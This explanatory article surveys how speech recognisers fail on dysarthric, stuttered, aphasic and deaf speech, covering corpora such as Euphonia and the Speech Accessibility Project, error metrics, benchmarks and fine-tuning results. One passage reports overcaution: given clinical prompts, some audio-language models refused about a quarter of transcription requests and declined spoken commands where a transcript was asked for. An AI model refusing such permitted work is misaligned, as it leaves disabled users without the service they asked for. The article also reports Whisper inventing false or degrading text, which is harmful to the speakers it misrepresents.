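# Speech recognition failures for people with disabilities and atypical speech

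## Atypical speech, the recordings collected of it, and how errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text for uses such as dictation, captions and voice assistants. It makes more errors on atypical speech, which differs from most training recordings because of a disability or condition. Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control muscles) can all cause atypical speech, and the term also covers stuttered and deaf speech. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives an example from a recorded interview in which a person who stutters says "I had therapy", repeating "the" and "th" before the last word. NVIDIA's Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", even though it was the best of the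 eleven recognisers (ASR systems) tested at recovering what speakers meant to say.

### Dysarthria and stuttering

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder in which damage to the nervous system weakens or distorts control of the muscles used to speak. The damage may be in the motor cortex, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum, the brainstem or the pathways that descend from the cortex, according to *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* (2026), a report on a single patient. Dysarthria can affect breathing, articulation, intonation and timing, so dysarthric speech does not always sound the same. Consonants become imprecise, the rate may be slow, hurried or uneven, and the voice may be breathy, harsh or flat.

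Parkinson's disease has the best-documented pattern. Close to 90% of people with the disease have voice or speech problems, which appear on average seven years after onset, according to *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease*. Their speech tends to be quiet and level in pitch, with blurred consonants and short rushes of words. ALS more often makes speech slow, strained and nasal. Because the disease progresses, a recording from last year may not match how the person speaks today. In cerebral palsy, stiff muscles or involuntary movements can make speech effortful and irregular. Low muscle tone affects articulation in many people with Down syndrome, some of whom also stutter. The effects of a stroke depend on which part of the brain it damages. A stroke may also cause aphasia, a loss of language that affects a person's words as well as their sounds.

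A diagnosis is only a rough guide to how a person speaks. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of recordings from 524 speakers, most of them with Parkinson's disease. Some spoke extremely fast and others extremely slowly, and seven had very long runs of stuttering.

Stuttering disrupts the flow of speech with repetitions, prolongations (sounds held too long) and blocks, in which the sound stops before or inside a word. These are called disfluencies, a term that also covers fillers such as "um", which everyone uses. A repetition may involve a fragment of a syllable, as in "bur bureaucratic", or a longer unit. Toyin and colleagues found that recognisers had the least trouble with prolongations, probably because a stretched sound is still the right sound, and the most trouble with repeated fragments and repeated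 units of several syllables.

### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A recogniser divides the audio into frames of a few hundredths of a second. A neural network computes how well each frame and its surroundings fit the possible letters or pieces of words, and a decoder assembles a probable text from those scores. The network learns from recordings paired with transcripts, so it links a word to the sounds it had in those recordings. Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, the University of Illinois engineer who leads the Speech Accessibility Project, said in IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible* that the available training speech came from people reading audiobooks, and that a person with atypical speech doesn't sound like any of them. His account fits the older research models best. OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of much more varied audio, although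 people with speech disabilities are presumably a small minority there too.

Different features of speech lead to different errors. An imprecise consonant may fit another word better than the one the speaker intended. A long pause can trigger endpointing, in which a voice system treats the speech as finished, and the rest of the sentence is lost. A repeated syllable may match the beginning of a new word, so "th the th" can become "the tape, the tape".

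The decoder's design also affects how repetitions are transcribed. Some recognisers, including Whisper and Canary, predict each piece of text partly from the text they have already produced, which favours fluent sentences and tends to remove repetitions. Others use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which relies more directly on the sound at each moment and so preserves more of the repetitions. Toyin and colleagues saw this difference even among NVIDIA models with largely the same training data, which suggests that the design is a cause.

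### The shortage of recordings

From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English corpus suitable for repeatable training and testing on dysarthric speech was UA-Speech, with 22 hours of recordings from 16 speakers. Whisper was trained on about 30,000 times as much audio. Zheng and colleagues note that over the same fifteen years, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for speakers without dysarthria. They name the lack of data as a primary cause of the difference. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the trends alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from scarce data and how much from dysarthric speech being harder to recognize.

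Researchers now have more recordings to choose from. The multilingual corpus *CANDOR* (2026) draws on more than twenty existing collections that include dysarthric speech, in languages such as Italian, Tamil, Hungarian and Akan. Two English-language collections are far larger than UA-Speech, and they differ sharply in who may use them.

**Project Euphonia.** Google launched Project Euphonia in 2019. Martin, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) report in *Project Euphonia* that the collection held over 1.5 million utterances from about 3,000 speakers by February 2025. Participants used a web tool to read phrases aloud, which were conversational remarks, commands to home devices or requests to caregivers. Knowing the text in advance made transcription cheaper and more certain, and short phrases were easier on people who find speaking tiring. However, reading aloud produces few of the false starts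 and rephrasings of ordinary talk, so accuracy on these phrases may overstate accuracy in conversation. A later extension to other languages was small, with 76 speakers of Japanese, 38 of Spanish, 14 of French and four of Hindi.

Only Google's researchers can train models on the collection, so outside teams cannot rerun Euphonia's experiments on the same recordings. Martin and colleagues cite participants' anonymity as the reason for not publishing the recordings. The project has since stopped collecting speech. Google Research's *FAQ* directs volunteers to the Speech Accessibility Project and to the Centre for Digital Language Inclusion in the UK, and offers developers open-source tools for recording speech and adapting models. Euphonia also advises the Speech Accessibility Project on data collection.

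The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) in October 2022 with backing from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft (Kurtzwell, 2022, *University of Illinois joins five technology industry leaders*). The companies fund the work, and the university recruits speakers and manages the data. The first five conditions the project covered were Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke.

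The Speech Accessibility Project wrote in August 2025 that recruitment was slow at first because potential participants did not know or did not trust the project, and some had bad memories of earlier research. It turned to organisations that already served these communities, whose staff often acted as mentors during recording. By the end of September 2025 the project had recordings from about 2,000 participants. They record at home on their own devices and receive up to $180. They read some of their speech from a screen, either commands for a digital assistant or sentences from novels. The rest is spontaneous answers to questions such as how they would spend a rainy day.

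To obtain the data, an applicant signs a data use agreement and submits a one-page proposal. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project* page lists a current package of 1,090 hours from about 1,130 participants, roughly fifty times the length of UA-Speech, and puts the number of organisations using the data at about 65. Users may develop commercial products with the recordings but may not share them with anyone who has not signed the agreement. They must also promise not to try to identify speakers, and must delete a participant's recordings if that person withdraws and the project tells them to. According to the project's *FAQ on using our data*, age, gender, race and region are provided only as totals for the whole group. An outside researcher therefore cannot use these records to check whether a recogniser does worse for, say, older speakers with the same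 condition.

From April to November 2023 the project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease, so the early releases consist mostly of their speech. In the November 2024 package, about 74% of the data came from people with Parkinson's disease, 14% from people with ALS, 6% from people with cerebral palsy, 4% from people with Down syndrome and 2% from people who had had a stroke, according to *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025). Speech-language pathologists rated some of the recordings on seven-point scales, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that their intelligibility ratings cluster heavily at the mildest level. An average error rate on these releases therefore mostly describes people with Parkinson's disease whom listeners can understand fairly well, and it may hide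 much worse results for others.

In May 2026 the Speech Accessibility Project began recruiting adults who stutter, in partnership with the nonprofit AImpower.org, and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing, in partnership with Gallaudet University. Raja Kushalnagar, who leads Gallaudet's part, attributes the distinctive features of deaf speech to speakers hearing less of their own voice.

### Why three states are excluded

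Residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, about 15% of the US population, cannot take part in the Speech Accessibility Project, even though the University of Illinois leads it. The project's *Frequently asked questions* cite state privacy laws as the reason but do not name a statute. All three states have laws on biometric identifiers, meaning bodily data that can identify a person, and all three laws cover voiceprints.

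The laws explain some of the exclusions better than others. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data. The definition of a "private entity" in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* leaves out state agencies, which may protect a public university but would not protect the five companies that receive its recordings. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* restricts the disclosure of voiceprints captured for a commercial purpose to a few listed situations, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026 it has exempted the training of AI systems that are not used to identify individuals, yet SAP was still turning Texans away that May. Washington's exclusion is the most puzzling. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.010* (2017) alone hardly explains it, because the definition there excludes audio recordings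 and data generated from them.

It is an open legal question whether training a model on someone's speech counts as taking a voiceprint. In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions in Chicago over the use of their voices to train AI, and the defendants include all five of SAP's funders (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). SAP's exclusions predate these suits, but the suits are an example of the kind of liability a cautious sponsor might want to avoid.

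### Word error rate and the choice of transcript

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a reference transcript, adds up the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower word error rate is better, and inserted words can push it above 100%. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) gives an example of an output full of repeated sounds that scores about 256%, although a reader can still follow it. In another of its examples, "open Duolingo" becomes "open gulamnba". The error rate is only 50% because one of the two words is right, but no assistant could open the app from that transcript.

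Errors in recognizing disfluent speech can be counted against either of two reference transcripts. A verbatim transcript contains everything the speaker produced, while an intended transcript removes the disfluencies to leave what the speaker meant to say. A therapist who wants to know where someone stutters needs the verbatim transcript, and a person dictating an email wants the intended one. If a speaker says "I I want to um go" and means "I want to go", an output that reproduces every word has a WER of 0% against the verbatim transcript. Its WER against the intended transcript is 50%, because it has two insertions and the reference has four words.

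SAP addressed this in its 2025 recognition challenge by scoring each utterance against both references and keeping the lower error rate. It also capped each utterance's error rate at 100% and gave longer utterances more weight in the average. The table applies the rule to three possible outputs.

| Output | WER against verbatim transcript | WER against intended transcript | Score under SAP's rule |
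|---|---|---|---|
| I I want to um go | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| I want to go | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| I won't go | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The rule avoids penalising a recogniser for a reasonable choice of style, but a buyer cannot tell from a perfect score whether the software will leave "um" in an email. Zheng and colleagues report that, with a Whisper model used as released, 11.86% of outputs in the final test scored better against the transcript without disfluencies and 3.48% scored better against the one with them. The choice of transcript made no difference for the rest. It matters much more in a collection of stuttered speech. Toyin and colleagues tested eleven models, and the one that ranked first on verbatim transcripts came fifth on transcripts of what the speaker meant to say. They also reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that evaluated both,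 so a WER for stuttered speech is often published without a clear statement of what counted as correct.

### Measuring whether the meaning survives

WER weights all words equally. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word in five and a WER of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which has a WER of 40%, but most readers would find it more useful.

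Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Counting spaces, the two outputs score 12% and 20%, so CER ranks them in the same order as WER. CER also gives lower figures than WER for the same text, so a CER from one study cannot be compared with a WER from another. Some researchers argue that CER matches human judgement better than WER, even in English. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) acknowledges this argument but keeps WER for comparison with earlier work.

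SAP's second measure, SemScore, is an attempt to score the meaning that an output preserves. It has three weighted parts:

SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × phonetic similarity

The entailment part is a language model's estimate of the probability that the output and the reference each follow logically from the other. BERTScore compares the two texts through numerical representations of their words in context. Phonetic similarity compares codes for how the words sound, so an error that a reader could work out by saying it aloud still gets credit. BERTScore alone would not be enough, because it gave 0.87 to a transcript that dropped "not" from a sentence saying a deadline was not flexible. On SemScore, where higher is better, "how do you feel exercise" gets 41.84% and "how to spell exercise" gets 90.36%, while WER ranks them in the opposite order.

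To set the weights, Phukon and colleagues had six people rate the same 100 pairs of outputs and references from 1 to 5, then fitted the formula to the ratings. In cross-validation, which tests a formula on pairs left out of the fitting, its scores had a correlation of 0.890 with the ratings. That is a good match, but 100 pairs is a small sample, and the raters were readers comparing texts, not the speakers. Across the 29 systems in the challenge, WER and SemScore had a correlation of −0.96, which means they usually ranked the systems similarly. SemScore is therefore most informative about individual sentences, where one wrong word can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

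## Tests of recognisers not adapted to atypical speech

Most people who dictate a message or turn on captions use a recogniser as its developer released it. Researchers test these unadapted recognisers by running recordings of atypical speech through them and comparing the output with a transcript. The results are close to what a new user would get, although the recordings are often cleaner and more scripted than everyday talk.

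### Dysarthric speech

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recognisers on 11,218 SAP recordings that clinicians had rated for severity. The 437 speakers had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The test left out stroke survivors because none had complete ratings. Scoring followed the lenient rule from SAP's 2025 challenge.

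Qwen3-ASR, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest word error rate (WER) at 13.4%. Whisper large-v3 came fourth at 14.4%, and the five best systems were within about one percentage point of each other. Model size had little effect on WER. Qwen3-ASR has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), while Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion, had a WER of 41.2%. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 came last at about 50%, mainly because it described the recordings instead of transcribing them when given no instructions. Asking it for a transcript cut its WER to 16.2%.

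The speaker's condition made far more difference than the choice among the leading recognisers:

| Recogniser | Parkinson's disease | ALS | Down syndrome | Cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 7.3% | 17.6% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Voxtral-Small | 7.5% | 18.3% | 25.7% | 34.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 34.8% |

About two-thirds of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, which lowers the averages. If all four conditions counted equally, Qwen3-ASR's WER would be about 20%.

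Errors also rose steeply with severity. The clinicians used scales from 1 (normal) to 7, and Moure and colleagues averaged the ratings for each recording. Qwen3-ASR's WER was 4.4% at level 1, 11.3% at level 2, 35.7% at level 3 and 47.7% at level 4. At level 5 it was 73.6%, but only ten recordings were that severe. The rise beyond level 2 was sharpest for cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. The overall WER of 13.4% mostly reflects levels 1 and 2, which made up 86% of the recordings.

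### Telling a model about the speaker's condition

Audio-language models accept written instructions with a recording. A clinic usually knows a patient's diagnosis, so describing it in the prompt might help a model transcribe the patient's speech without further training. Moure and colleagues tested this on ten models, giving each the same recordings with increasingly detailed prompts. The simplest prompt was a request for a transcript in English. The next gave the diagnosis and its usual effects, such as slurred words and unusual stress patterns in cerebral palsy. The fullest added the clinician's ratings, for example 4 out of 7 for imprecise consonants.

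None of the ten models improved meaningfully. The largest drop in error rate, 0.6 percentage points, was not statistically significant, and several models got much worse. The error rate of a Gemma 4 version that reasons in text before answering rose from 30.2% to 50.4%, largely because its transcripts left out more words. With clinical prompts, about 24% of another version's outputs were refusals, up from 2.4%. Short commands to a digital assistant caused the most problems, because the model often declined to carry out the command instead of transcribing it.

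To test whether the clinical content mattered, the team replaced it with the profile of a speaker who had a different condition, with unrelated text of the same length, or with generic transcription instructions. They ran these controls on two models.

| Prompt | Voxtral-Small | Gemma 4 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical information | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| Correct clinical profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| Another speaker's profile | 19.0% | 38.3% |
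| Unrelated text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| Generic instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

The wrong profile worsened Voxtral-Small's results almost exactly as much as the right one, and unrelated text caused most of the same decline. The models therefore seem to have reacted to the extra text and hardly at all to the facts in it. Moure and colleagues also rule out prompt length as the cause. That is convincing for Gemma, but the generic instructions worsened Voxtral-Small's results by 1.4 points, so length may have played a small part there.

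One exception, outside the main group of ten, was IBM's Granite-Speech 3.3, whose WER fell from 23.7% to 21.3% with the full profile. Without the wrong-profile control, we cannot tell whether the clinical details helped or whether any additional text would have done the same. Fine-tuning on SAP recordings had a much larger effect than any prompt, cutting Voxtral-Small's WER from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers it had not been trained on.

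### Commercial services and severe dysarthria

The SAP ranking covers models that researchers can download. Ali Alsayegh and Tariq Masood tested eight paid services on 17 and 18 September 2025 for *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The providers have since released newer models. The recordings came from TORGO, a small corpus with eight dysarthric speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS.

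For the two speakers with mild dysarthria, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a WER of 0.9% and Whisper 1.6%. For the two with moderate dysarthria, the best services had WERs of about 18%. For the four with severe dysarthria, WERs ranged from 51.8% (AssemblyAI) to 68.8%. The results for mild dysarthria are encouraging, but they come from two people wearing head-mounted microphones. Alsayegh and Masood also left out utterances shorter than three words, which excluded the one-word commands that many communication aids and smart-home devices depend on.

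Across the eight services, about 10% of transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were perfect and 28% had a WER of 100%, so an average WER of 50% or 60% does not mean that about half of every sentence came out right. Results also differed widely between people in the same severity group. The average across services was 49.3% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 77.5% for another.

Some of the wrong transcripts were fluent enough to mislead a reader. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost". It also produced text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe recordings. A short instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim made these language switches much rarer and cut GPT-4o's WER on severe speech from 60.1% to 54.5%. A longer prompt, with a warning that the speech might be slurred or slow, lowered it to 52.9%. For the smaller GPT-4o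 Mini, the two prompts worked almost equally well. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for an English transcript, consistent with the SAP finding that describing the speaker added little. Google's Gemini 2.5 models rarely switched language and did not consistently benefit from prompts.

### Stuttered speech

Toyin and colleagues ran their eleven models on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank, a collection of interviews with people who stutter. The table gives WER for five of the models.

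| Model | Intended transcript | Verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.85% | 21.95% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.13% | 25.01% |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 28.30% |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer (CTC) | 25.60% | 25.49% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 17.20% |

Canary's lead on intended transcripts and the NVIDIA CTC model's lead on verbatim ones fit their designs. Canary's decoder draws on the text so far, and a second "you're" straight after the first is an unlikely next word. A CTC model instead labels each short stretch of sound with a letter, a word piece or a blank, then merges identical neighbouring labels. A repeated word stays in the transcript because other letters separate the two copies. A prolonged sound becomes a run of the same label, which the model merges into one letter, and this may partly explain why prolongations cause few errors. Design does not fully explain the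 results, because Fast Conformer also uses CTC but did about equally well on both kinds of transcript.

The two leading models made different mistakes on repeated fragments. Canary replaced the fragment with an extra word and changed the end of the sentence, turning "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff" into "just kind of your bureaucratic self". The CTC model kept the fragment but wrote it as "bu". In other samples it misspelled or dropped whole words, turning "you're you're you're a bully" into "you your your bolly".

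Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, compared recognition of stuttered and fluent speech from podcasts. They transcribed 2,621 three-second clips, including 542 fluent ones. Sridhar, who stutters, corrected the stutter labels on about a quarter of the clips, partly because the original annotators had confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation. Measured against transcripts of what the speakers intended to say, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 23.0% on fluent clips and 42.0% on stuttered clips. Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just", caused the most errors.

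The same version of Whisper scored 16.13% on FluencyBank. Even the fluent clips had many errors, probably because three-second clips give a decoder little context, so the gap between fluent and stuttered clips is more informative than either figure alone. The earlier *Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six recognisers on real stuttering and on synthetic stuttering added to read speech, but scored them only against intended transcripts.

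Newer versions of a recogniser can be worse at some things, such as verbatim transcription. Whisper large-v2 transcribed one clip as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", while large-v3 transcribed it as "so just". Large-v3 was also worse than large-v2 at reproducing repeated words.

### Comparisons with typical speakers

The SAP, TORGO and FluencyBank tests measured error rates for people with atypical speech, but not how much higher those rates are than for typical speakers. The SAP and FluencyBank tests had no group of typical speakers, and Alsayegh and Masood left out the seven typical speakers in TORGO. Recordings of typical speakers made for other purposes are a poor substitute, because the microphone, topic and recording length all affect WER.

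*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it, all from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Word error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia on every service. Rev AI did best, with 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The difference remained when the team matched 1,224 recordings from each group on age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, background noise and number of words.

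These transcripts date from October 2023, so the gap may be different on current services. Microsoft's service might also do worse in everyday use than it did in the test. Its default setting stopped transcribing during the long pauses that are common in aphasia, so Mei and colleagues switched to a continuous mode. A customer who kept the default could have lost the rest of the sentence, much as voice assistants cut people off.

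Results also vary widely among people with aphasia. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper large-v3 had an average WER of 38.4% for speakers with aphasia and 25.0% for older people without it. Rates for individual speakers with aphasia ranged from 5.1% to 102%. The highest rates came from Whisper omitting stretches of speech and inserting long passages that nobody had spoken.

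### Invented text

Researchers call such passages hallucinations. They can be more dangerous than ordinary mistakes such as garbled words, because an invented sentence may look normal. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured hallucinations in 13,140 AphasiaBank segments from people with and without aphasia. They ran Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for long outputs that differed between the two runs. A manual check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate may have been higher, because the method would miss invented text that was the same in both runs.

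Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Some added violence, and others added false names, relationships or illnesses. In one case, a man described his wife making a doctor's appointment, and Whisper added a remark about someone having "quite a handicap". In another, it ended the transcript of a Cinderella retelling with "Thank you for watching!" Long pauses made inventions more likely, which puts people with aphasia at particular risk because they often pause to find words.

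Newer tests on recordings without speech support the link between silence and invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper-1 service produced text for every clip without speech. A decoder that relies partly on likely wording can continue a sentence even when the audio contains no speech. These percentages do not show how often this happens to people with disabilities, whose recordings contain speech as well as pauses.

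Sridhar and Wu found that Whisper large-v2 invented text in 14% of stuttered clips, while the newer large-v3 did so in only 2.9%. The rates for fluent clips were about 3% and 0.9%, so large-v3 still invented text about three times as often when people stuttered. Repeated sounds remained the main trigger, at 6.9%. Some of the invented text was degrading. For example, large-v3 transcribed a stuttered "earth" as a string of "oink".

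*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a later test of a version of Whisper modified for verbatim transcription, using the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. The modified version produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck repeating phrases on ten of the recordings. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because those recordings were singled out after an earlier model had failed on them. A different model would probably do better on them even if it failed just as often elsewhere.

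For dysarthric speech, Moure and colleagues counted outputs with more errors than the reference transcript had words. These made up 2.6% of Voxtral-Small's outputs when the prompt simply asked for a transcript, and 8.3% when it included the full clinical profile. The measure also counts refusals and repeated phrases, and it can miss a short invented sentence at the end of a long, accurate transcript, so these rates are hard to compare with those for aphasia or stuttering.

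### Deaf speakers

Recent error rates for deaf people's own speech are hard to find. According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), recognisers consistently do worse on the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, whose rhythm, articulation and intonation can differ from the fluent speech in most training data. This claim summarises earlier research and is not a new measurement of current systems.

Much of the research on deaf people and speech recognition is about captioning other people's speech for them. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), for example, examines whether transcripts are accurate enough for this purpose. A recogniser could do well on that test and still fail when a deaf person speaks. The ranking of 25 recognisers does not cover deaf speakers either, because its recordings date from before SAP recruited them.

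## Training experiments with recordings of atypical speech

Developers can either train one speaker-independent model on recordings of atypical speech from many people, hoping it will also work for new speakers, or adapt a model to one person. Personalised models usually make fewer errors, but the person has to supply recordings, which is hard work for someone who finds speaking tiring. Both approaches mostly rely on fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of recordings.

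### Google's personalised models

Project Euphonia began with personalised models because people with the same condition can sound very different. In *Project Euphonia's Personalized Speech Recognition for Non-Standard Speech*, Shor and Emanuel (2019) describe how Google fine-tuned parts of a recogniser trained on thousands of hours of typical speech for individuals with ALS. The 67 volunteers read about 36 hours of simple sentences in total. The standard recogniser transcribed one speaker's "Come right back please" as "Cameras object", while the fine-tuned one transcribed it correctly. In one of the two designs tested, fine-tuning only two layers of the network gave 91% of the improvement. This suggests that the model mostly had to learn new sounds for words and could keep what it had already learned about English.

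In a much larger study, *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each of 432 people who had recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6%, against 31% for recognisers trained on typical speech. In *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*, Tomanek and MacDonald (2021) reported that the median for severely affected speakers giving commands to home devices fell from about 89% to 13%.

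The personalised models also made fewer errors on average than three speech professionals who each transcribed 30 utterances per speaker, especially on severely affected speech. The comparison favoured the models, though, because each had trained on hundreds of recordings of the speaker reading the same kinds of phrase, while the professionals, unlike relatives or carers, did not hear the person every day. The models performed worst on dysarthria from cerebral palsy. Background noise and a shortage of training phrases were associated with higher error rates even for people with mild impairments.

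### How much a person has to record

Euphonia asked most participants to record 1,500 phrases, which took them four to seven hours. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) tested how well models worked when trained on fewer phrases. They trained models for 195 people on different numbers of phrases and counted a model as successful if its WER on home commands was 15% or lower. At that level, Google Assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly. The table gives the share of speakers whose models reached this target.

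| Severity | No recordings | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Most people with mild impairments reached the target with fifty phrases, which is less than four minutes of speech. Nearly a third of those with severe impairments missed it even with all their recordings, typically well over a thousand phrases. For conversation, the target was a more lenient 20% error rate, but about half of the people with severe impairments still missed it.

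The study included only people who had recorded more than 1,000 phrases, so it left out anyone who could not record that many. It also tested unscripted speech from 15 speakers. On that speech, models trained on 250 phrases read aloud made 45% fewer errors than the unadapted recogniser, so the benefit extended beyond reading aloud.

### One model for everyone

SAP started with a single shared model, which Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Speech accessibility project*, fine-tuned on recordings from 211 people with Parkinson's disease and tested on 42 others. WER fell from 36.3% to 23.7%. The original recogniser had a WER of only 3.4% on typical speakers, so most of the gap remained. The original recogniser was also weak by later standards. In SAP's 2025 challenge, a Whisper model with no extra training had a WER of 17.82%, though on a different test set, made up largely of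 Parkinson's speech.

Google then added atypical speech to the training data of a large general-purpose recogniser. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) mixed 1,158 hours of Euphonia recordings into roughly 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech, without marking which recordings were atypical. On new speakers reading new phrases, WER fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mild impairments, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderate ones and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. Errors also fell by 26% in spontaneous conversation, even though all the added recordings were of people reading prompts.

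Adding the Euphonia recordings to training did not raise WER for typical speakers of US English, which stayed at 13.5%. This removes one reason a company might have for leaving atypical speech out of its main product. But when the team drew on the recordings much more often during training, WER for mildly affected speakers rose to 15.1%, worse than with no Euphonia recordings.

Tobin and colleagues compared the single model with personalised models on the same recordings. The single model's WER was 28.8% before the added data and 17.5% after it, while the personalised models scored 11.3%, so the added data closed 64% of the gap. However, the personalised models were much smaller, with about 140 million parameters against two billion. When the single model also used the smaller design, the added data reduced its WER from 38.2% to 26.4%, closing only 44% of the gap. The team did not personalise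 the large model, so its WER after personalisation is unknown.

### The 2025 SAP challenge

SAP's 2025 challenge gave teams the same 290 hours of training recordings from 369 people. SAP kept the test recordings on a private server and ranked the entries on how well they transcribed 50 new speakers saying sentences that were not in the training set. Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries. The best one had a WER of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for unadapted Whisper large-v2. Ten teams did not beat that Whisper model's WER, even with access to the training recordings.

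The winners were Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, who described their method in *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. They reasoned that an already very accurate recogniser would be the best one to adapt, and chose NVIDIA's Parakeet. They matched the transcripts to the audio so that they could cut long recordings into sentences, fine-tuned the model on those sentences, and averaged the parameters of several versions saved during training. Kaito Takahashi, the team's leader, told the Speech Accessibility Project that they had "only tested a simple approach". The runner-up, a fine-tuned Whisper model, had a WER of 10.03%.

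As in SAP's other early releases, most of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 76% of the test recordings by length. The winning model's WER, averaged over speakers, was 9.61% for Parkinson's disease and 5.05% for ALS. Zheng and colleagues could not give separate results for cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke because the final test had too few speakers with those conditions.

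### The 2026 SAP challenge

The second challenge has a better balance of conditions. Its training set contains 875 speakers, of whom 311 have Parkinson's disease, 167 have ALS, 167 have cerebral palsy, 145 have Down syndrome and 85 have had a stroke. These counts come from dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a page describing a fine-tuned model on the sharing site Hugging Face. People with Parkinson's disease make up a much smaller share of the hidden test sets, at 13 of 193 speakers.

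The Speech Accessibility Project also added a live transcription track, which judges entries on speed and accuracy, and made character error rate (CER) the main measure. Teams whose systems no rival beats on both speed and accuracy will share $10,000. The project says the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted the challenge as one of its 16 competitions for 2026. The organisers had not released results from the deciding test set when one team described its entry in November 2026.

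That team, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, described its system in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026). They started from the same Parakeet model as the 2025 winners, fine-tuned it on about 950 hours of SAP speech and likewise averaged several versions. On the other hidden test set, their CER was 7.81%, against 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Their WER was 11.69%, higher than the 2025 winners' 8.11%, but the speakers are too different for the two figures to show a trend.

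The systems lost little accuracy when transcribing live. The fastest entry, which ran on ordinary processors, had a character error rate of 8.07%. The first word that was not later revised appeared after a median of 0.42 seconds, and the final text appeared a median of 0.44 seconds after speech ended.

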